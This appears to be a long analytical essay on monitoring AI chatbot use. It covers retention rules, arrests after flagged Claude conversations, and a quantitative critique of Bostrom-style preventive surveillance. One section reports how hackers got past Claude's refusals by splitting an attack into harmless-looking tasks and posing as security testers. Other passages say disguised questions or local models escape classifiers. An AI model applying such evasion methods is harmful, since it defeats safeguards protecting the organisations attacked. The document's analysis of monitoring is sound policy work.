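Anthropic applies stricter recording rules to its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which are generally available. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept all inputs to these models, and all their outputs, for 30 days. The rule also applies when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services.

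This changed nothing for consumers, whose chats the company was already keeping, but it affected businesses, some of which had an arrangement called zero data retention. Anthropic no longer offers that arrangement in any workspace where people can use a covered model, though eligible customers can keep it for older models. A law firm or hospital that wants the strongest model must therefore let Anthropic keep its data for a month, which it could avoid by using a weaker model. Approved partners with access to Mythos, which has capabilities unavailable to the public, can't opt out either. Automated systems check the retained data by default.

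The argument for keeping a record is that fifty questions about a virus or a network over three weeks may look harmful even if any one of them looks harmless. The identity checks on consumers seem to be a separate measure. Techzine suggested that Anthropic wanted them to bring back Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the US government had blocked for foreign users shortly after their release. But Shihipar, speaking for Anthropic, said the checks were "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout", according to The Next Web.

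### The Florida arrest

According to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026), someone using Claude under the name "Carli" wrote at 5.10 a.m. on 26 September 2026 that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office in Lee County, Florida. At 1.07 a.m. the next day, a message from the same account mentioned a new gun and a "last chance". Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, staff reviewed them and the company contacted law enforcement. Deputies identified a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs and detained her at home without incident.

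The sheriff later said the woman had told deputies that she used Claude as a diary. The Polish broadcaster RMF24 relayed reports that she denied intending an attack (*Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*). She faces up to 15 years in prison.

Almost all of this comes from the arrest report, which the local broadcaster WINK News described and other outlets repeated. Tom's Hardware checked the court records and found a felony charge dated 30 September for a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism. When these accounts appeared in early October, Anthropic had not publicly confirmed how it handled the conversation. Its published policies describe the same sequence of automated flag, human review and possible disclosure, which makes the police account plausible but is not evidence of what happened in this case.

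According to the arrest report, a second-hand source on the software, Anthropic monitors chats for key phrases and threatening content. Anthropic itself describes classifiers, which can consider the surrounding text as well as particular words. The difference affects how often the system would mistake a joke or a line of fiction for a threat, and an arrest report is a poor source for determining which description is accurate.

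The charge also raises the question of whether Florida's statute covers messages to Claude. It applies to threats sent, posted or transmitted in a manner in which another person may view them. A threat in a private paper diary presumably would not qualify, but a message to Claude may, partly because Anthropic's staff can read it. If a court accepts that reasoning, the company's monitoring will have helped make the message an offence as well as providing the evidence for it. In an earlier case under the same statute, OpenAI reported a ChatGPT user to the FBI over messages about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation, so the court probably didn't have to decide this question.

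### Katzrin and Namyangju

A later case shows the same process crossing borders. On 29 November 2026, Israeli prosecutors indicted a 41-year-old man from Katzrin, in the Golan Heights. He had allegedly told a chatbot that unless it explained how he could take away his wife's freedom "without blood", it would watch him load a gun and kill her. The Times of Israel's *Man indicted after allegedly telling AI chatbot he wants to kill* (2026) relied on a police statement and did not name the chatbot.

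Asianet Newsable's *'Delete The Entire Chat'* (2026), relaying Ynetnews, reports that Anthropic's safety systems flagged a Claude conversation of 12 November as an emergency. By that account, the information went to an international law enforcement agency and then to the Israeli police's national cyber unit, which received technical details including an IP address. The man using Claude had asked it to delete the whole chat, but the information still reached investigators.

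Police seized the man's licensed handgun, and his wife told them that he had threatened to kill her. Gulf News' *He told AI he wanted to kill his wife. Police came knocking* cites a Jerusalem Post report that he faces two counts of making threats. In this case the police had evidence from outside the chat, however they were alerted.

A man in his forties in Namyangju, near Seoul, disliked Claude's answers and wrote on 24 November that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and ship the explosives as cargo. Anthropic sent his messages and user information to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. Officers searched his apartment on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby, and found nothing. He told them he had been swearing at the AI as a joke.

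AFP, in The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*, reported that the police had closed the case, while IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) reported that they were still considering whether a threat written only to a chatbot could be a crime. It is also unclear which personal details Anthropic sent. Anthropic was both the supposed target and the one that decided whether the threat was worth reporting.

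The search took place eight days after the message, even though Anthropic had contacted the FBI immediately, according to reports citing police. A real bomber could have acted in that time, so an international tip that takes a week to lead to a search falls well short of Bostrom's preventive policing.

All the police reports described here concern threats of ordinary violence, not attempts to make a weapon of mass destruction, and the people involved used accounts that the police could trace. The reports are therefore little evidence of whether monitoring would catch a careful attacker. Companies are under pressure to report more, though. British Columbia, for example, has sued OpenAI for not warning police about a school shooter whose account the company had flagged months before the shooting.

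### Who else can obtain the records

Once a provider keeps a record, courts and investigators can try to get it. In *US v. Heppner*, the defendant argued that his conversations with Claude were confidential in the way that talks with a lawyer are. Judge Jed Rakoff held that the conversations qualified for neither attorney-client privilege, which protects communications between client and lawyer, nor the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. According to TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree*, he reasoned that a chatbot's user can't have the relationship with the platform that a client has with a lawyer.

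Rakoff is a trial judge, so his ruling does not bind other courts. He decided whether these conversations were privileged, not whether police need a warrant to get a user's chats from a provider. Still, a court may read what people write when they use a chatbot to think through their legal troubles.

Courts can also make a provider keep or hand over data that it would otherwise delete. TechRadar reports that a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over more than 20 million ChatGPT logs in its copyright dispute with the New York Times. The court wanted the logs as evidence about OpenAI, and none of the users had to be under suspicion. In the UK, people can ask a company to erase their data, but a legal duty to preserve evidence generally takes precedence.

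Investigators can sometimes get a user's AI conversations without going to the provider. A University of Missouri student allegedly told ChatGPT that he had damaged 17 parked cars and asked whether he would go to jail. Police found the conversation on his phone, which he had let them examine, and it became evidence for felony charges.

In a survey by DuckDuckGo, a search company that markets itself on privacy, up to 75 per cent of respondents were unaware that law enforcement could subpoena their chatbot conversations. Some companies now offer chatbots with encryption that prevents even the provider from reading conversations. The provider then has no readable text to give a court, but its staff and servers also can't check conversations for threats.

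### From provider logs to the person

Provider monitoring misses anyone who uses an encrypted service of this kind or runs an open-weight model on their own machine. To cover these users, an authority would have to monitor something else, and each wider form of monitoring has its own gap. The table lists these wider forms in order, with their status in late 2026.

| What is under watch | What the watcher learns | Who watches | Who or what escapes | Status |
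|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI provider's service | Questions, answers and account details | The provider's software and some of its staff | Users of open-weight models or unreadable services | Exists |
| Rented computing power | Who rents machines and how heavily they use them | Cloud companies, and governments that require reports | What people ask a model on a rented machine, and people who own their hardware | Customer records exist; wider duties to verify and report are proposals |
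| AI chips | Where the chips are and perhaps what kind of work they do | Chip makers and export authorities | Models that run on ordinary computers | Mostly proposals |
| Personal devices | Everything a person types or sees on the screen | Software makers or a state | Altered or offline devices, and anything done away from a screen | The technology exists; a universal requirement is hypothetical |
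| The person | Actions, speech and surroundings | A state | People in countries that refuse to take part | Hypothetical |

The strongest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary home computer, so many people who want to run one privately have to rent machines. A customer who rents a bare machine from Amazon's cloud and installs an open-weight model has no AI provider, whereas Anthropic's 30-day rule still applies to anyone who uses a covered model such as Claude Fable 5.1 through the same cloud. Amazon knows who is paying and how heavily the machine is used, but it would have to search the rented machine to find out what the customer asked the model.

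In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models. Such a rule would reveal little about how people use a finished model, because answering one person's questions takes far less computing than training and looks much like any other small job.

People can also buy the hardware. Members of the US Congress proposed in 2025 that exported AI chips should be able to report their location, and researchers have suggested chips that could help verify limits on training. These measures suit large training runs, which use thousands of chips in one place. They would probably miss a single machine at home, and would not cover the graphics cards already in millions of home computers.

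How much use escapes monitoring at this point depends on how large a model has to be to be dangerous. If only the largest models can help someone cause a catastrophe, monitoring providers, cloud companies and specialised chips could cover most of the risk without looking at anyone's personal computer. If a model that fits on a laptop can do the same, its use can be observed only on the laptop. The measured lag of a few months between closed and open-weight models doesn't settle which case applies, because the leading open-weight models are also very large.

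Software that records computer activity is already common. Some employers install it on their staff's machines, and Microsoft's Recall feature takes frequent snapshots of the screen and stores them on the user's own computer. Apple announced in 2021 that iPhones would compare photos with known images of child abuse before uploading them to its cloud storage, but abandoned the plan after strong objections. A government could in principle require every device to detect AI use and report it.

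Pervasive surveillance would begin with a requirement that personal devices run software to look for hidden AI models. No one can tell in advance which activity is relevant, so the software would have to examine all activity on a device, and almost everyone has a phone or computer. A cloud company that checks its customers or an authority that tracks chips learns much less about individuals.

Provider monitoring is harder to classify. Anthropic's software examines what a great many people write, but the company does this under its own rules, and people can choose not to use Claude. If a state made every provider send it all conversations, it would have general surveillance of AI use through providers. It would learn a great deal about people who confide in chatbots, but it would see only what they told an AI system.

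Even compulsory monitoring of devices would miss an old computer that never goes online or printed instructions on a workbench. To see what someone does in a garage or a home laboratory, the authorities would need something like Bostrom's freedom tag. The tag would also record people who had learned the same technique from a library book or a friend. If nothing less than the tag would work, that would be because the dangerous act is easy to hide, which is true wherever the person learned how to do it.

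## How reliable monitoring would have to be

Bostrom writes that preventive policing would need "extremely high reliability", but he doesn't put a number on it. Multiplying four quantities gives a rough one:

Expected attacks per year = users × share willing to attack × yearly chance that a willing person succeeds × share of attacks not intercepted

Suppose 1.2 billion people, a round figure for the scale of AI use, use systems capable of helping with a catastrophic attack. Suppose one in a million of them would want to carry one out, which is roughly Bostrom's guess at the share of people in the apocalyptic residual. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that each of these people has a 1 per cent chance per year of succeeding if nobody intervenes. There would then be 1,200 willing people and, without monitoring, an average of 12 successful attacks a year.

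At that rate there would be 1,200 attacks in a century, and the authorities would have to stop 99.92 per cent of them to let only one through. Even this may be too lax for a weapon that devastates civilization in a single use. If attacks happen independently, an average of one successful attack a century still leaves a 63 per cent chance of at least one in any given century. For a 90 per cent chance of none, the authorities would have to stop 99.991 per cent.

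Less reliable monitoring reduces the risk by less than the share of attackers it stops. Bostrom expects that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, and stopping half of all attackers would leave the same number of attacks. By the same reasoning, stopping 99 per cent of attackers would cut the risk by only about half.

To intercept an attack, software also has to flag the person, a reviewer has to recognise the danger, and the police have to arrive in time. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, all three work 97 per cent of the time, which lets through about one attack every three years. The later steps have been slow in practice, with delays of four days in the San Francisco case and eight in Namyangju.

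On the other hand, monitors usually get more than one chance. Bostrom writes that how feasible it is to intercept an attack depends on how long the attack takes to prepare, how observable the preparations are, and whether they look different from permitted activity. Someone who spends months asking an AI system for help leaves a long record of requests. If monitors had ten independent chances to notice, and noticed half the time on each, they would catch 99.9 per cent of attackers. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. Someone who can disguise a question well enough to fool a classifier once can probably do it again, and someone who runs a model at home avoids all ten checks.

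### Unwatched users

Monitoring can't stop attacks that use unmonitored AI, so its coverage, the share of capable AI use that is monitored, limits how many attacks it can intercept. If 10 per cent of capable use is unmonitored, and attackers choose unmonitored models as often as everyone else does, about 1.2 attacks a year would get through even if monitoring of the other 90 per cent were perfect. That is 120 times the target of one a century.

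The table shows the expected number of successful attacks per century at different levels of coverage, depending on how many of the visible attackers the authorities stop.

| Coverage | Authorities stop 99% of visible attackers | Authorities stop 99.9% | Authorities stop all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 131 | 121 | 120 |
| 99% | 24 | 13 | 12 |
| 99.9% | 13 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 12 | 1.2 | 0 |

Coverage and skill count equally in this calculation, but coverage is the limiting factor in practice because better classifiers do not raise it. At 90 per cent coverage, raising the interception of visible attackers from 99 to 100 per cent prevents 11 more attacks a century. Raising coverage to 99 per cent instead, with skill unchanged, prevents 107 more.

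Nobody can measure the private use of downloaded models, so the 10 per cent is another assumption. It may be too low, since a person planning mass murder has more reason than most to avoid a monitored service. If half of the 1,200 willing people used unwatched models, six attacks a year would get through.

Unwatched models may also be less useful to an attacker, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months and take more skill to set up. If they gave an attacker only a tenth of the chance of success, an unwatched 10 per cent would produce about one attack every eight years. That would be a large improvement but still twelve times the target rate, and it would last only until open-weight models became good enough for the attack.

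The same arithmetic applies between countries. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's users declined to monitor them, its users would account for 12 attacks a century. Bostrom notes a similar gap in the rules for staff who handle dangerous pathogens. No global body coordinates these rules, so a bad actor can look for a country with lax ones.

### The most uncertain assumption

A tenfold error in any of the inputs changes the result tenfold. The number of users is probably right to within a factor of a few, but the share of willing people could easily be ten times too high or too low. The yearly chance of success matters most, because it could be wrong by a factor of thousands. Without monitoring, 1,200 willing people would carry out fewer than one attack a century if that chance is below about 1 in 120,000. If it is 10 per cent, they would carry out 120 a year, and the authorities would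 have to stop 99.992 per cent of them to keep the rate below one a century.

The case for very reliable monitoring depends on whether an easy method of mass destruction exists. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) defines the "Friendly World Hypothesis" as the view that such methods are extremely unlikely to be found, even if policing and governance stay as they are. Nielsen held this view for most of his life, and he thinks many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious without arguing for it.

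His best example of misplaced confidence is Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and said, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. The example shows that experts can badly underestimate a new weapon, but not that they usually do, since people tend to forget the many weapons that experts rightly dismissed.

Nielsen adds that the chance of success depends on more than the laws of physics. For instance, whether a virus can start a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems already cope with it. The chance can therefore change over time, and a society can lower it without monitoring anyone.

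The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that 1 per cent a year is too high for novices using mid-2025 models, since few participants finished the core tasks even though they did not have to hide or spread anything. The trial is a poor guide to later models and better-trained attackers.

### False alarms

Monitoring that catches nearly every attacker will also flag innocent people. If the software catches 99 per cent of the 1,200 plotters in a year and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it flags 1,188 plotters and about 1.2 million innocent people. Because plotters are so rare, a person it flags has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one.

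With a false-positive rate ten times lower, about 0.01 per cent, the authorities would still jail about 120,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every plotter. Bostrom thinks a frightened public might accept that ratio. He also mentions a policy of locking up anyone who, judging by unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city, which would allow roughly the same ratio.

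These rates are per person per year, but software checks individual conversations. Suppose each user has 500 conversations a year and the software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them at random. About 39 per cent of users, or some 470 million people, would get at least one false flag every year. To keep the yearly rate at 0.1 per cent per person, the software could wrongly flag no more than two conversations per million.

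A second check would help. Suppose human reviewers clear 99 per cent of the innocent people and correctly recognise 99 per cent of the plotters. That leaves 12,000 innocent people and 1,176 plotters still flagged, or about ten innocent people for each plotter. But the share of plotters caught falls to 98 per cent, which lets through about one attack every four years. Each further check that clears innocent people also risks clearing some plotters.

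Bostrom suggests that the second check might involve sending an anonymised video to 100 random citizens and passing it to the authorities if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. With 1.2 million false alarms a year, this would require about 120 million viewings, which a large population could manage. But it would work only if the viewers could tell a plotter's laboratory work from a hobbyist's, and most people couldn't.

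How many false alarms a society can tolerate depends on what happens to the people flagged. A wrongful police raid does far more harm than a chatbot wrongly refusing a question. Bostrom mentions milder responses than prison, such as barring people under weak suspicion from the equipment and materials for an attack, or putting freedom tags only on "individuals of heightened concern". In this example, that would mean tagging 1.2 million people instead of 1.2 billion. Any plotters the software missed would go untagged, so it would need to catch nearly all of them.

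### Phone records and data mining

The best evidence on bulk surveillance comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The Board is an independent US agency, and its members had access to classified material. It examined a programme that the National Security Agency (NSA) started after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls, including the numbers, times and durations but not what people said, and kept them for five years.

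Analysts could start a search of the database only from a number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. They could then look up that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and the contacts of that second group. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would cover about a million numbers.

The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also knew of no case in which the programme directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years the programme arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. It was somewhat useful for showing that foreign plots had no American connection and for finding contacts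 of known suspects. The work on contacts largely duplicated the FBI's own.

This is strong evidence that collecting nearly everyone's data doesn't by itself reveal unknown attackers. It is weaker evidence about monitoring AI use, because the NSA didn't have the calls' content, but an AI company can read what its users write. There may also have been few plots to find, in which case even an excellent system would have found little.

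A National Research Council committee examined the underlying method in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). The committee wanted the government to give high priority to detecting attacks before they occur, but it warned that imperfect knowledge of what to look for "will necessarily draw unwarranted attention to many innocent individuals". Errors in the data make this worse, for example when software merges two people's records into one file. According to The Noisy Channel's *NRC Report Data Mining Won't Find the Terrorists* (2008), which relayed press coverage, the committee called the automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal".

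The National Research Council also explained that data mining catches credit-card fraud but is less helpful against terrorism because so little is known about the patterns that indicate terrorist activity. A bank sees many confirmed frauds and can train its software on them, and a mistake usually leads only to a phone call with the customer. Language models have removed part of the obstacle since 2008, because software can now interpret a conversation in context and detect a stated intention. But developers have no real conversations that led to a civilization-scale attack, so they would have to train their classifiers on invented ones.

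The committee pointed out that a real threat requires both capability and intent. A monitor reading chat logs can detect a request for capability, such as a question about growing a virus, much more reliably than it can detect intent. The people who made threats to Claude in 2026 were easy to flag because they said they intended harm, whether or not they meant it. A serious attacker would have strong reason not to mention their intent.

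### Misuse that AI companies have caught

AI companies publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign, GTG-1002, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

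The hackers got round Claude's refusals by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security firm that was testing defences. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over a ten-day investigation, it banned accounts and notified the affected organisations.

The case shows that a provider can catch skilled attackers who are trying to hide, but Anthropic caught them after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Three months earlier, in August 2025, it had reported that a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them before the company stopped him. Late detection can still limit the damage from espionage or extortion, but it may be useless once someone has released a pathogen. GTG-1002 was also unusually conspicuous because it involved thousands of requests at a speed no human team could match. Someone who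 asked a few careful questions about a virus each week would be much harder to notice.

These accounts include only the misuse that companies detected. A company that reports ten campaigns may have missed one or a thousand, so the reports can't be used to calculate the share of attackers that monitoring catches. A company could estimate that share by paying testers to pose as attackers and counting how many it caught. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,200, it would have to run about 3,600 such tests without a miss. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers who use the service and are no more inventive than the testers.

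### The size of the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom bases his one-in-a-million figure on the variety of human character. He argues that some fraction of people will take almost any action, however self-defeating, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He sees similar motives in criminal hackers, some of whom have disabled city services for ransom, but he grants that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon.

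Research on omnicidal actors, people who would kill everyone if they could, is good evidence that such people exist, but it doesn't provide a better estimate of how common they are. The philosopher Émile Torres, in *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), discusses the kinds of people who might want to kill everyone and their motives. Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman, in *Existential Terrorism* (2023), found that several violent groups had shown an interest in harm on this scale but that their ambitions had vastly exceeded their capabilities.

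Mass shootings allow a crude comparison. The Violence Project, an American research group, counts roughly 200 people who have killed four or more others in public shootings in the United States since 1966. That is fewer than one in a million of the people who lived there during the period. Very few of the killers wanted to end civilization, so by this measure one in a million looks too high an estimate of the share of people who do. But the count leaves out people who wanted to kill on a large scale and lacked the means or the nerve, and an AI system might supply the means. If the true share were one in ten million, the authorities would need to stop about 99.2 per cent of attacks to limit successful ones to one a century.

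The share might also change. Bostrom expects a first successful attack to make the idea more prominent everywhere, so a single failure of monitoring could increase the number of people who try. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that surveillance itself could enlarge the residual. He compares the residual to the richest 1 per cent, whose membership changes every year, and says researchers should ask what experiences bring people into it.

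He argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, suffers persecution herself, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If expanded surveillance and policing drift towards totalitarianism, they could create more people like her, and the greater danger would then seem to justify more surveillance.

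Ćirković supports this with a fictional character and with scholarship on the nihilism and misanthropy that totalitarian regimes encourage. He offers no data on how often repression makes people want to destroy civilization rather than overthrow the government. He suggests that opponents of totalitarianism may be easier to deradicalise, because their opposition probably has a moral basis. He presents his argument as an addition to Bostrom's and accepts that something like the High-tech Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

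Surveillance that stops half of all attackers achieves nothing if it also doubles their number. If it intercepted 99 per cent of attackers, the residual would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the benefit, but a ninefold increase would be enough if it covered only 90 per cent of attackers and intercepted 99 per cent of those. Radicalisation is therefore most dangerous in a system that is intrusive enough to cause it but misses many attackers. It would also raise the standard for a reliable system, because if the residual grew from 1,200 people to 2,400, the authorities would have to stop 99.96 per cent of attacks instead of 99.92 per cent to hold them to one a century.

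## What surveillance would cost and whether it can be limited

Surveillance that radicalises people defeats its own purpose. Even if surveillance worked perfectly, it would do other harms, mostly to people who never thought of attacking anyone. Bostrom names the main ones only briefly because he considers them well known. The economist Robin Hanson objected to this in "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson argued that anyone who looks to the distant future for new reasons to strengthen government should also look there for new dangers in doing so. An obvious example is software that can interpret recordings of everyone's life, which earlier police states did not have.

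### Opponents are easier to find than attackers

A government that people can't vote out usually falls when enough of its opponents, soldiers and officials act together. They first have to find one another, and pervasive surveillance would expose them while they were still few. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and adds that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

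A surveillance system far too weak to prevent a catastrophe could still keep a government in power, because breaking up an opposition group takes a much lower detection rate than stopping a lone attacker. If the software has a 1 per cent chance of detecting any given person, a lone attacker has a 99 per cent chance of escaping. If an opposition group has 1,000 members, and detecting one of them exposes the rest, its chance of escaping is about 1 in 23,000.

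East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180. The government fell in 1989 anyway, largely because the Soviet Union would not send troops to save it. At the same ratio, watching the whole world would take about 45 million loyal staff. Software that interprets surveillance recordings would replace most of them, removing most of the expense and most of the people who might refuse an order.

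### Conformity without a dictator

An elected government could do similar harm if most voters wanted it to. Bostrom warns that people with unpopular beliefs or ways of living could no longer protect themselves by staying anonymous.

Patchy enforcement lets a society find out that a law is wrong. Sex between men was a crime in England and Wales until 1967, but the police enforced the law unevenly, so many men lived together, met others and eventually argued in public for reform. If everyone had worn Bostrom's freedom tag, the police would have known about every offence, and some of the people who made the case for reform would have been in prison.

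Bostrom partly answers this by limiting his claim. His argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. But the limit describes how a government ought to use the system, and the cameras would record every other act too. A supermajority rule also would not protect a minority that nearly everyone despises.

### Self-censorship

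People who think they are being recorded may also stop saying things that nobody would have punished. Bostrom expects them to become "guarded and blandly conventional". This harm can occur even if nobody misuses the recordings or looks at them.

The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the extent of the agency's surveillance. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney published a study of monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from the start of 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising, but after the revelations they dropped by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the method, and the upward trend ended. Articles on other subjects showed no similar drop, so a general fall in Wikipedia traffic was not the cause. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 is harder to rule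 out as a cause, because it had raised interest in terrorism just before views fell.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches over the same months. They had people rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the government, and found that searches for the riskier terms fell by a few per cent. Searches for personally embarrassing subjects also fell in some countries outside the United States. The drop was much smaller than on Wikipedia, but it suggests that people also avoided subjects unrelated to terrorism.

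Both studies compare behaviour before and after an event. The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff instead ran an experiment with 255 participants, reminding some of them that the NSA monitors online activity. She then showed the participants an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. The reminder made people who thought their opinion was unpopular less willing to express it, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. Surveillance may therefore have the strongest silencing effect on people who support it. But the participants only said what they would do, on one subject, just after reading the reminder.

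None of these studies measured AI chatbots, where the effect could be larger because people tell chatbots things they would never type into an encyclopedia. It could also be smaller, since many users don't realise that anyone could be watching, as the DuckDuckGo survey found. News of arrests such as the one in Florida may change that. A provider could check whether such news makes people censor themselves by comparing how often they raised subjects such as depression, abortion or drug use before and after it spread.

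Self-censorship would also make monitoring less effective. Careful attackers would be among the first to stop asking revealing questions, along with honest virologists who feared being flagged by mistake. The provider would then have fewer suspicious conversations to examine and a worse idea of what innocent ones look like.

### From mass murder to petty crime

People planning mass destruction are so rare that the police would almost never use a surveillance system reserved for catching them. But it would record burglaries, tax fraud and drug use every day, and victims would reasonably ask why the police were ignoring the evidence.

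Bostrom counts this use as an advantage. He thinks that a system that worked as intended could nearly eliminate many forms of crime, reduce the need for harsh penalties, and would increase trust between strangers. These would be real benefits, but they make it harder to limit the system to preventing catastrophes. He suggests that the High-tech Panopticon might pay for itself, but that depends on the money it would save on ordinary policing, courts and prisons. If the authorities used it only against mass destruction, taxpayers would have to cover the full cost, about $1.12 trillion a year at his assumed price.

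The same drift happens with smaller powers. In 2008 a local council in Poole, England, followed a family for about three weeks under a surveillance law better known for its use against terrorism and serious crime. The council suspected them of lying about their address to get a child into a popular school. A tribunal later ruled the surveillance unlawful, but the family only found out they had been followed because the council told them.

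Monitoring of AI use has already spread in this way. AI companies' safety systems are meant to detect misuse involving weapons of mass destruction, among other things, but every police report described earlier concerned ordinary violence. Few people would want a company to ignore a credible threat to shoot someone. Because each extension is easy to defend by itself, a limit based on the seriousness of the crime tends to weaken.

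### A system on standby

Because an attack might come with only hours of warning, Bostrom suggests building the surveillance system early and leaving it mostly unused. He quotes a 2013 objection from the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined a state that requires cameras in every home and whose officials, for many years, scrupulously turn them on only with a warrant. The cameras would be hard to remove, and someone panicked, malicious or too sure of their own judgement might eventually gain control of them. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and grants that a state runs the risk even if it never intends to become totalitarian.

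If a surveillance system had a 1 per cent chance of being abused each year, the chance of abuse over 50 years would be about 40 per cent. If 100 countries each had such a system, one a year would be abused on average. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, but any steady yearly risk accumulates for as long as the system exists.

Standby would not prevent self-censorship either, because citizens couldn't verify that the cameras were off. In the original panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century prison design, prisoners could not see into the central watchtower, so they had to behave as if a guard were always there.

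General AI makes it harder to know when to switch on a standby surveillance system. In Bostrom's example of the blogger, the signal is public. But if an AI system works out the method for one user on a home computer, nobody else learns of it until the attack. Standby surveillance might work against a secret that leaks, but catching an attacker who rediscovers it privately would require a system that is already running.

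A standby surveillance system would also have to work almost perfectly from the first day. Engineers can't tune software to tell a plotter's kitchen from a hobbyist's without recordings of many real kitchens, so they would have to run the system on a large number of people beforehand. More thorough testing would therefore mean more surveillance while the system was supposed to be on standby.

### Starting while things are calm

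Bostrom also argues that building a surveillance system early might make tyranny less likely, because a careful system could keep a frightened government from rushing out a cruder one in a crisis. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a crisis produces a rushed system, and a 50 per cent chance that a rushed system leads to tyranny. The risk of tyranny from waiting is then 10 per cent, so starting early is safer only if the early system has a less than 10 per cent chance of leading to tyranny.

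There is some evidence that crises produce bad systems. After the September 2001 attacks, the NSA ran its phone-records programme for more than four years on the president's authority before a court approved it. A programme that began with public debate and court review would probably have had better safeguards.

But building a surveillance system in calm times doesn't prevent a later crisis. When one comes, the government in power will already have the system, and the public may be as frightened as if it had never been built. A public frightened enough to accept the mass jailing of innocent people, as Bostrom expects, is unlikely to insist on privacy rules written ten years earlier. The chance that a system built in calm times leads to tyranny therefore has to include the chance that a later crisis removes its safeguards, which could easily raise the total above 10 per cent.

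His fallback argument is that the protection might justify even a net increase in the risk of tyranny. That may be so, but relying on it means giving up the claim that starting early is safer for freedom.

### Whether the world needs it at all

Other critics doubt that surveillance is the right response. In the same Overcoming Bias post, Hanson wrote that he had not yet seen data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle have about the same theoretical lethality per dollar. Heavier weapons also need large support teams.

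This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the danger is already growing. It is weaker against the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is about a single invention that breaks with the past, because a steady record so far would look the same whether or not such an invention lies ahead. Hanson also worried that policy does badly when it starts from extreme and unlikely cases, as he thinks it did with nanotechnology. For any extreme scenario that calls for more government, someone can always offer another that calls for less, and it is very hard to say which deserves more weight.

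Ćirković also argues that Bostrom's remedies start too late, because they police technologies only after someone has invented them. He would rather map the possible technologies in advance, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that the dangerous ones, Bostrom's "black balls", are never invented. He compares this to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to someone who knows nothing about cars, but a mechanic has a good enough mental map of the parts to find the fault. To those who think the task impossible, he answers that many confident predictions of impossibility have failed, including one by the mathematician John von Neumann in 1949 about the limits of computers. But those failures also count against his proposal, because they show how badly brilliant people predict technology. A detailed map of the dangerous technologies would be useful to attackers too, so its makers might need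 to keep it secret, and the difficulty of keeping dangerous knowledge secret is what started the argument for surveillance.

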